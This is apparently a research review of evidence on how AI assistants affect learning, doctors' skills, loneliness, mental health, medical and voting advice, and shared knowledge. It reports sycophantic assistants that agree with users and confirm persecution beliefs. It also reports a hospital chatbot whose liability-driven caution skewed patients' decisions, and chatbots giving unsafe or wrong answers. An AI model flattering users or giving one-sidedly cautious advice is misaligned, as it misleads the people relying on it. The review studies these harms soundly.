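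Teachers can help keep learners working. They led the sessions in Sierra Leone and in a Nigerian trial that Contractor and Reyes describe, where students used Microsoft's ordinary Copilot assistant in after-school English classes. Teachers may matter more than the design of the software, since a better tutor would not help pupils who never open it. In China, pupils could already get tutoring tools at little or no cost, but most chose general assistants that gave quick answers.

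Incentives may matter for the same reason. A student who expects to answer questions without AI has much more reason to ask it for an explanation than one who will get full marks for a copied answer. Strömberg and colleagues suggest giving more weight to closed-book assessments. They also think parents and teachers may be more effective if they monitor the time and effort pupils put into homework rather than the marks they get for it. But Chinese pupils did worse even on entrance exams that decided which school or college they attended, so high stakes alone are not enough. The reward may be too distant, or pupils may not realise that AI is harming their learning.

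These explanations remain tentative because the trials differ in many ways at once, including the learners' ages, the subjects taught and the length of the study. They also compare AI with different alternatives. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) distinguishes between comparing AI-assisted practice with unaided practice and comparing it with no extra practice. Practice with an assistant might teach people less than unaided practice but more than no extra practice.

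### Two papers that journals withdrew

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. It reported that ChatGPT had a very large benefit for learning, 0.867 on a scale similar to standard deviations. Other researchers cited the paper more than 500 times, and it has since been retracted, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

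The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. Government Technology reports that the notice cited "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" but listed no specific errors. A separate critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, alleges many mistakes in the data that Wang and Fan took from other studies. Strömberg and colleagues cited the meta-analysis in June 2026, but only as background, so the retraction does not affect their results.

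A paper that seemed to support the opposite view had problems too. In April 2026, the consultant Sarah Baldeo published a survey of 1,923 adults who had done work-like tasks with AI. The title mentioned cognitive harm, but the study measured people's confidence and their reliance on AI, not their skills. Critics found that some reported results appeared mathematically impossible, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*. Baldeo answered some of the criticisms and blamed one misleading chart on a rendering error. The journal investigated the paper and has since retracted it, after Baldeo refused to share the data with the editors, according to Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*.

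Neither retraction shows whether AI helps or harms learning. The two results are no longer usable as evidence, and neither is any summary that depends heavily on them. Even an accurate average would be of limited use here, because it would mix tools that give answers with tools that withhold them.

### Doctors working without AI again

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied examinations that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it.

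Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4% when they worked without it, or about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000. We would expect this kind of decline if doctors had come to rely on the AI to notice growths. If so, the result would support the assumption behind Caosun and Aral's augmentation trap that skills fade as people use AI.

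But as Trattner points out, comparing results before and after AI arrived cannot separate its effect from other changes at the same time. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The Chinese study could use never-adopters to estimate what would have happened without AI, but the colonoscopy study had no similar group of doctors. Other evidence on whether workers lose skills is mixed. The customer-support agents worked faster during outages than they had before getting the assistant, and Trattner describes a decision-making experiment in which people's skills did not measurably decline after AI help.

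A stronger colonoscopy study would randomly assign clinics to introduce AI either immediately or later, and all the doctors would continue to do some examinations without it. If detection in those examinations fell only at the clinics already using AI, deskilling would be a much more convincing explanation.

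## Does emotional support from an assistant last, and does it replace people?

Researchers studying emotional support mostly have to ask people how depressed, anxious or lonely they feel, whereas they can test for a lost skill with an exam or by counting the growths a doctor finds. People's answers depend on when they are asked. Someone may feel better straight after a conversation with an assistant but no better a month later.

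### Chatbots built for therapy

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed to treat depression and anxiety. One is Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built with generative AI. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned each participant to Therabot or a waiting list.

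Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than being on a waiting list did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Among people at risk of an eating disorder, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% on average, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The researchers compared the improvements to those from ordinary outpatient therapy, but they had to rely on other studies for this because their own trial had no group that saw a therapist. People on a waiting list may also put off looking for other help, which makes any treatment look better by comparison.

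*The therapeutic effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based chatbots* (Zhong, Luo and Zhang, 2024) combined 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 SD and anxiety by 0.19 SD relative to comparison groups. That would move a person with typical symptoms from the 50th percentile of severity to about the 40th for depression and the 42nd for anxiety. The benefits appeared after four weeks and were larger after eight. Three months later, the researchers found no substantial effect on either condition.

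The review covered therapy chatbots, not general assistants. According to APsA's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, they mainly used cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong (2026), in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, list all 18 as "AI-driven", but therapy chatbots of that period often worked very differently from ChatGPT. In another review they describe, 12 of 15 trials with young people tested chatbots that picked their replies from a prepared set.

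It is also uncertain whether the benefit disappears after three months, because only two of the 18 trials followed people for that long. Tieu and colleagues also describe a larger review of 32 trials, which found short-term benefits but no statistically significant long-term ones. So there is reasonable evidence that these chatbots help for a month or two, but very little either way about what happens afterwards.

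Newer reviews have not settled the size of the effect. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026) reports a reduction in depression of 0.55 SD across 27 trials, about twice the earlier estimate, but rates the certainty of the evidence as low. The trials' results varied so much that the effect in a new, similar setting could plausibly be anything from a reduction of 1.23 SD to an increase of 0.13 SD. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (2026) finds a reduction of 0.40 SD in depression and almost none in anxiety. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (2025) concludes that chatbots that run on large language models, such as Therabot and ChatGPT, still lack robust evidence because too few people have taken part in studies of them.

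### An assistant that always agrees

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than therapy chatbots. These assistants tend to be sycophantic, partly because training rewards answers that people like.

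*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of how sycophantic assistants affect people's relationships. In one, 592 Americans discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Compared with the neutral group, those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make the other person understand them (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). The study measured people's expectations after a single conversation, not how any later conversation with the other person went.

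The longer trial lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 Americans. Three groups each had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to agree with people, stay neutral or challenge them. A fourth group had no assigned assistant. The conversations covered situations where agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

After three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the assistant as to friends and family. However, they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt about as well understood by the people in their lives.

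Satisfaction can be compared only between users of the two assistants, because the group without one did not fill in the weekly surveys that measured it. It is therefore unclear whether the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The researchers had also planned this measure as exploratory, so the result would be more convincing if it were replicated.

In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. About 55% picked the sycophantic assistant. They were more likely than others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. This complicates the argument that adults should judge the tradeoff for themselves, because people were choosing the style that had made others less satisfied with their friends. But the loss in satisfaction was small, at 0.19 points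 on a seven-point scale, and some people might knowingly accept it for the comfort.

Advice from an assistant might also change how people feel about asking others. By the end of the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose model had no personal information and people whose model remembered earlier sessions had both become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose model drew on a questionnaire showed no such drop for friends and experts. The researchers suggest that a model using facts from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so is a less natural substitute for a friend. That explanation is a guess, and the trial was too short to tell whether the change would last.

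### A month with a friendlier chatbot

In their main experiment, Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of an openly available language model to make it friendlier or more distant. The friendliest version joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user, while the most distant was formal and businesslike. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the experiment talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal matters, and others British politics.

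In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging over time and the distant ones more engaging. The friendly versions also lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation, by 2.5 points on average, but this benefit shrank over the month too.

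Attachment followed a different course. People with a friendly version were about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and the gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, even though they felt less understood by the AI over time. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of some dependencies. Kirk and colleagues would expect one extra person to show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendly version instead of a distant one. The pattern is a warning sign, but the people who showed it did not necessarily have a problem with their AI use.

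After four weeks, the assistant's friendliness had made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health. The emotional health score combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the social health score combined questionnaires on loneliness and social ties.

| Comparison after four weeks | Emotional health | Social health |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly versions against distant ones | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |
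| Emotional topics against political ones | −0.06 SD (−0.11 to −0.01) | not reported as a clear difference |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. They are narrow enough to rule out more than a very small benefit from friendliness, so this null result is much more informative than most.

The second row is more surprising. People who talked to the AI about their feelings every day for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked to it about politics. To find out whether the emotional conversations did harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once. The emotional group was about as healthy emotionally as these people, and the political group was a little healthier. This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm. But people weren't randomly assigned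 between the studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

The participants were a cross-section of British adults who talked to the assistant on a schedule, and many probably had no pressing problem to discuss. Someone who turns to an assistant during a divorce might benefit more. The experiment supports the criticism that ratings collected immediately after a conversation overstate how much people will value a friendly manner later. The most appealing version was only moderately friendly, and the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway to that level.

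### Why lonely people and heavy users overlap

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice mode or in a more engaging voice mode. The researchers asked some participants to discuss personal topics and others impersonal ones, and let the rest choose. The first summary of the results, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), linked personal conversations to greater loneliness, and impersonal ones to greater emotional dependence among heavy users.

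The updated report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. It found no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

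Loneliness may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it. Suppose there are 200 people, half of them lonely, and a chatbot that has no effect on anyone. If 60 of the lonely people and 20 of the others talk to it every night, 75% of the nightly users will be lonely (60 of 80), against 33% of everyone else (40 of 120). If the chatbot instead helps 15 of its lonely users stop being lonely, nightly users will still be more likely to be lonely than everyone else, at 56% against 33%, so a helpful chatbot would look harmful in a survey.

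Lonely people could be both the most likely to start using a chatbot and the most exposed to its effects. Loneliness normally pushes people to seek company, much as hunger pushes them to eat. A chatbot that eases loneliness might weaken that push, leaving someone comfortable enough not to call a friend but no less isolated.

One way to separate cause from effect is to measure the same people twice. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personalities such as fictional characters and romantic partners. A year later, 439 of them answered again, including 108 who had stopped using the service.

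People who were using chatbots more intensively at the follow-up, or confiding in them more, reported lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had felt a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lost human contact mainly explains the lower well-being, but their estimates suggest a smaller role. Time spent with people accounted for only −0.02 SD of the total link between intensive use and well-being, which was about −0.08 SD. The remaining −0.06 SD was not statistically significant, but this does not show that it is zero.

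Measuring people's well-being at the start accounts for differences that already existed, but not those that arise during the year. A break-up, for example, could make someone unhappy, reduce the time they spend with others and lead them to use a chatbot. The researchers also measured in-person contact only at the follow-up, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use or isolation came first.

The study lost 63% of its participants, largely because about 60% of the original group had left the survey platform. The people who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who dropped out. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for what happened later to the people who dropped out. Some may have quit Character.AI and felt better, and others may have become much worse.

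### Two weeks without an assistant

A deactivation experiment avoids much of this difficulty because researchers randomly choose which existing users stop. Zhao and colleagues asked 306 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 others to do so for one day. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84% used it most often for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices.

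| Outcome | Two weeks without AI, compared with one day | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 SD | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD | No, narrowly |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 SD | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 SD | Yes |

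Neither mood nor general well-being changed significantly. In daily reports, the difference in social contact grew over the two weeks, as we would expect if people were gradually finding other ways to get things done.

Few participants used ChatGPT mainly for company, so it was probably not replacing friends directly. Some people who gave up AI wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. A question about dinner can lead to a conversation about something else, and asking an assistant removes that chance to talk. But only 8% of the people who gave up AI explicitly mentioned asking others for help they would have sought from it, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. Others said they had more free time or fewer distractions.

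Zhao and colleagues found an effect on loneliness when Kirk and colleagues did not. This may be because the American participants in Zhao's study stopped using a tool they had been using instead of asking people, while the British participants in Kirk's study added a few minutes of conversation to their normal lives, whichever version of the assistant they talked to.

Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but not among those who used it for more hours a day. The first result fits the idea that an assistant becomes harder to replace as people build it into their routines. But people chose when to sign up, so the result could also reflect some other difference between early adopters and later users.

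### How far to trust the deactivation result

The effect on loneliness is small and uncertain. The reported significance level implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect might be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. When a study is too small to reliably detect an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large.

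All participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. That is about $170 a month, well above the average of $124.50 in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, so most users would probably accept it. But the offer would tend to exclude the small group who value AI most, perhaps including people who depend on it for emotional support. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how they would cope without it.

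Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have reported feeling less lonely because they expected to. The comparison group took a one-day break to reduce this problem, but giving up AI for a day is much easier than giving it up for two weeks. However, people trying to please the researchers would probably have reported a better mood too, and participants' reported mood did not improve.

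The comparison group also had more drop-outs, with 74% completing the final survey, against 86% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks. The bonus may explain the gap, since it was $80 for the full two weeks and $5.71 for a single day. If the loneliest people were the most likely to leave the comparison group, the group would look less lonely than it was, and the experiment would understate the benefit of stopping. It would exaggerate the benefit if the least lonely were more likely to leave. Results were similar when the researchers gave more weight to participants who resembled those who had dropped out, but that only corrects for traits they had measured.

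At the follow-up two weeks later, 442 of the 625 participants remained, which makes the larger reduction in loneliness at that point harder to interpret. People who had stopped using AI for two weeks said they were still using it less than the comparison group, which could explain a lasting effect. But ChatGPT records from the participants who shared them showed no significant difference in use.

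Despite these weaknesses, the experiment is better evidence than surveys of heavy users that ordinary use of an assistant can replace some human contact. It does not show that years of use made people lonely. A two-week break may prompt people to contact friends, but this effect may wear off after a few months.

### People with nobody else to ask

An assistant can replace human support only for people who already have some. Tieu and colleagues point to people in remote areas, people who avoid clinics because of stigma, and homeless people, who often have a phone but no access to mental health care. Many people in these groups would otherwise get no help. A chatbot is available at three in the morning and can reply in the person's own language.

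Trials that compare therapy chatbots with a waiting list cannot show that a chatbot matches a therapist, but the comparison is roughly the right one for someone who would otherwise wait indefinitely. Compared with waiting, the chatbots usually reduce depression by a modest amount over a month or two. That would be well worth having for someone who cannot see a clinician, even if the benefit later faded.

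The argument is weaker for general assistants and AI companions, because developers did not build them to treat anyone. The Therabot researchers wrote in their trial report, as quoted by Psychiatric News, that existing companion chatbots can be highly engaging but "are not trained or evaluated" for treating clinical symptoms. Dartmouth reports that even Therabot still needs close oversight by clinicians, which an isolated user lacks.

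It is also unclear whether isolated people face more risk from an agreeable assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the main effects of sycophancy were stronger in people with weaker social networks, even though friends might be expected to protect a user by offering a second opinion. Nobody has run a long trial that gives a general assistant to people with no other support and compares them with similar people who go without.

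### Rare and severe harm

Average effects can hide severe harm to a few people. Kirk and colleagues cite lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users and reports of mental health crises among vulnerable people, as well as research suggesting that chatbots can ease suicidal thoughts. The reports show that severe harm is a serious possibility, but not how often it happens or how often an assistant prevents it.

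The trials are far too small to answer this. If 2,000 people used an assistant for a month and none came to serious harm, that would rule out only monthly rates above about 1 in 670, by the same arithmetic as for years without a catastrophe. A harm to 1 in 10,000 users would probably not appear in such a trial, but it would affect 120,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

Counting cases among the public would not be enough either. With so many users, some will have a crisis in any given week for reasons unrelated to AI, and some of those will have told an assistant about it beforehand. Researchers would need to know how many crises the same people would have had without the assistant. Sharma and colleagues rated 0.076% of Claude conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs, but that figure measures how often risky conversations occur, not how many people were harmed.

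The trials of general assistants also recruited adults and monitored them, but several of the reported deaths were of young people who used chatbots on their own. About three quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, according to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite.

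## Better answers for each person, and what happens to shared knowledge

Nearly a quarter of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues sampled were requests for information. A good answer helps the person who asked, but if people stop working things out together in public, everyone may eventually have less shared knowledge to use. Researchers have tested individual answers in large trials, but the argument about shared knowledge still depends mostly on theory.

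### Health advice at home

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 British adults read descriptions of medical problems, then said what might be wrong and chose a response, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A comparison group used whatever they normally would, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

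People with an assistant were no better than the comparison group at choosing the right response, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. That group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Yet the models did very well when the researchers gave them the whole description directly.

| Who named at least one relevant condition? | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Model working alone from the full description | 91% to 99% |
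| Model at some point in a conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant in the final answer | under 35% |

Much of the knowledge was lost in the conversations between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. When a model made several suggestions, participants also often failed to pick the correct one. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

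This is strong evidence that a model's exam score is a poor guide to how much it helps patients. It is weaker evidence about today's assistants, because all three models are old and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone who is really ill might describe their symptoms more fully.

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied real questions instead. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. A Gemini model rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers called a conversation high-risk if any reply scored 3 or lower. In each country, between 21% and 26% of conversations were high-risk by this definition. When the Gemini model also saw what users had revealed about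 their health in earlier conversations, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. For instance, advice to fast may be fine for most adults but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. The rise is surprising because the newer models have far more medical knowledge. People may have asked them harder questions, and a long conversation has more chances to contain a bad reply. No clinician checked the ratings, which measure risk rather than actual harm.

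In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors judged 5% to 13% of answers from four older chatbots unsafe. ChatGPT Health reportedly underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, but that figure comes from 33 of 64 answers about variations on just four cases, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). Unlike the British trial, these studies had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether people would have done better without the assistant, which matters most where people have no doctor to see.

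### Before and during a visit to the doctor

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits at a large Chinese hospital, in which some patients were randomly offered a chatbot before their appointments. Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, from a baseline of 23%. Only 17% of them used it, so the implied effect on prescriptions among users was about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.17).

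The changes matched the chatbot's advice. It attached warnings to about 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicines, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' fear of legal liability, since a company is more likely to be blamed for a harmful drug than for an unnecessary test.

Fewer antibiotics may be good for patients. Chinese doctors often overprescribe them, and patients with access were no more likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. But these patients were less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. The researchers do not say whether patients were better off overall. The experiment shows how a developer's caution can influence thousands of medical decisions in the same direction, including cases where the caution is wrong.

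An assistant's design may matter here, as it does with tutors. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with assistants that guided American adults through preparing for an appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more thorough and about equally safe, and more of the people who had them felt prepared. Every participant used AI, so the study cannot show whether AI is better than writing a list of questions on paper.

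An assistant can also reach patients through their clinician. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of training provide much of the primary care, often with no senior doctor to consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave 52 of 103 officers an AI system that checked their notes and suggested changes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The system cost about four cents per patient.

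Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, though the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

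The officers' decisions did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used the AI. This may not have changed the results much because most patients recovered anyway. In addition, officers fully followed only 20% of the 1,000 most urgent alerts that experts reviewed, although the experts considered 92% of those alerts safe and appropriate.

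### Voting, news and false beliefs

In an October 2026 test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, seven chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers to 14% of questions about how to vote in the US midterm elections (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The error rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got similar results on the web.

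Whether a chatbot with a 14% error rate helps or harms voters depends on what they would have done otherwise. Suppose the official election website is wrong on 2% of questions and people who guess are wrong on 40%. The chatbot then misleads some people who would have checked the website and helps some who would have guessed. It reduces total mistakes only if more than about 32% of its users would otherwise have guessed, and nobody has measured that share.

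News answers had more problems. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. According to DW, one of the broadcasters, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, often poor sourcing, and 20% contained major factual errors. Broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, so they are not neutral judges, but they also report progress. In a comparison limited to the BBC, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, according to the EBU and BBC.

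Assistants can also correct people's mistakes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, while others discussed an unrelated subject. Among those who discussed the theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory. An assistant that tends to agree with its user might support the theory instead, as in the Claude conversations that confirmed people's theories of persecution.

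### How good advice could shrink what everyone knows

Even if every answer were correct, the way people get answers could still do harm. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) build a mathematical model in which people need both general and personal knowledge to make a good decision. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone, while personal knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case. The two are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. In the model, personal knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, just as a list of symptoms is little use to someone who knows no medicine.

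People acquire personal knowledge through effort, and the same effort adds a little to general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix their own software, but may also post the solution online. Each person's contribution to general knowledge is an externality. It is too small to affect what they can draw on, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to work.

In the simplest version of the model, a person's welfare is

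chance of getting the general part right × chance of getting the personal part right − cost of effort

In the model, an assistant gives accurate personal advice, so people have less reason to find things out for themselves. They make less effort and add less to general knowledge. Nobody is making a mistake, because the advice leaves each person better off at the time.

General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and technologies appear. If *X* is how precise it is now, *c* is what people add and *d* is how much the world changes, then

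next *X* = 1 / [*d* + 1/(*X* + *c*)]

For example, if *d* is 0.25, a stock of 1 stays at 1 only while people add about 0.33 in each period. If an assistant halves their contributions, the stock falls to 0.90 in the next period and would eventually settle at 0.74 if people kept contributing at the lower rate. But contributions may fall further, because as general knowledge declines, people learn less from studying their own cases and so make even less effort.

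### Why more accurate advice can leave people worse off

The following invented numbers show how welfare can rise and then fall. They leave out the effort people save, which is a benefit in the model.

| Assistant's advice | General part right, in the long run | Personal part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Fairly accurate | 75% | 70% | 53% |
| Accurate | 55% | 90% | 50% |
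| Very accurate | 30% | 98% | 29% |

Between the last two rows, better personal advice adds about 4 percentage points, while weaker general knowledge subtracts about 25. Advice that is already good has little room to improve, and losing general knowledge does more harm when little of it remains. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, welfare in their model rises with the assistant's accuracy up to a threshold and falls beyond it.

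How far general knowledge can fall depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its rewards. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward for extra effort makes people cut their effort by about a third (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%). If they respond less strongly, a more accurate assistant still lowers general knowledge, but any community that starts with some will settle at a positive level.

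If they respond more strongly, a community whose general knowledge falls below a tipping point makes less and less effort until nothing useful remains, while a community above that point can maintain its knowledge. A more accurate assistant raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community loses its useful general knowledge, however much it had at the start.

In the collapsed state, people make no effort and have no useful general knowledge. The assistant still provides accurate information specific to each person, but nobody can use it. Old books might survive, but the world they describe would have changed.

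### Sharing more, or making the assistant worse

One of the two kinds of policy the model supports is helping people pool what they learn, for example through public forums, professional networks and open repositories. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

The other is to make the assistant less accurate on purpose. If general knowledge has fallen too far, a regulator would first suppress the assistant's personal advice completely, so that people had to learn for themselves. Once knowledge had recovered, the regulator would allow the advice again but permanently cap its accuracy at the level that maximises welfare.

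Setting the cap would be risky. For a very large community with a tipping point, the model implies that the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy that causes complete collapse. A regulator who overestimated the collapse level by 25% could therefore set the cap high enough to allow a collapse. Developers also have no incentive to make their own products worse, as Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, and countries would struggle to enforce a common limit. Kallel and El Louadi consider better sharing much more promising.

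Sharing knowledge has difficulties too. Fetzer's *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* argues that markets pay well for private predictions but poorly for checking claims in public. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. In the model, separate systems for particular places or topics improve what people learn, but replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. This is a reason for concern if millions of people consult the same few assistants.

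### Assumptions behind the collapse

No one has measured how strongly effort responds to AI in the way the model requires. Kallel and El Louadi expect the response to vary widely. Doctors have to train for years regardless of what an assistant can do, and they risk their licences if they stop thinking, but someone planning a holiday has no such reason to keep making an effort. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that professional standards can make effort less responsive. The Chinese pupils who used AI cut their homework time by about 30%, so effort can fall sharply, but homework adds almost nothing to public knowledge.

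The model also assumes that people try less as general knowledge gets worse, but they might instead try harder when advice starts to fail them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation in which people could learn for themselves or copy an AI system that tracked the population's average. The simulation reproduced Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying does not make a population more successful on average because the copied knowledge goes out of date. The paradox disappeared when people could reject the AI's answer and relearn after it failed. This kind of correction is easier when failure is obvious, as with broken software, than when it takes twenty years to show, as with bad financial advice.

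People in the model are all alike, and each generation chooses once and is then replaced. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real communities include older experts who pass on knowledge because they care about their successors or their reputation. A better assistant wouldn't remove those motives. Even a few such people would keep adding to general knowledge after everyone else had stopped, so general knowledge could never fall to zero.

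This is a good argument against predicting total collapse, but a weaker one against predicting a large decline. If the experts contributed only a little, a community could still settle at a much lower level of knowledge than before. There may also be fewer experts in the future if beginners get too little practice.

### When AI adds to general knowledge

In the basic model, the assistant contributes nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's weakest assumption and point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures that biologists everywhere can use. An assistant can also help a programmer turn a private fix into clear public instructions, adding more to shared knowledge with less effort.

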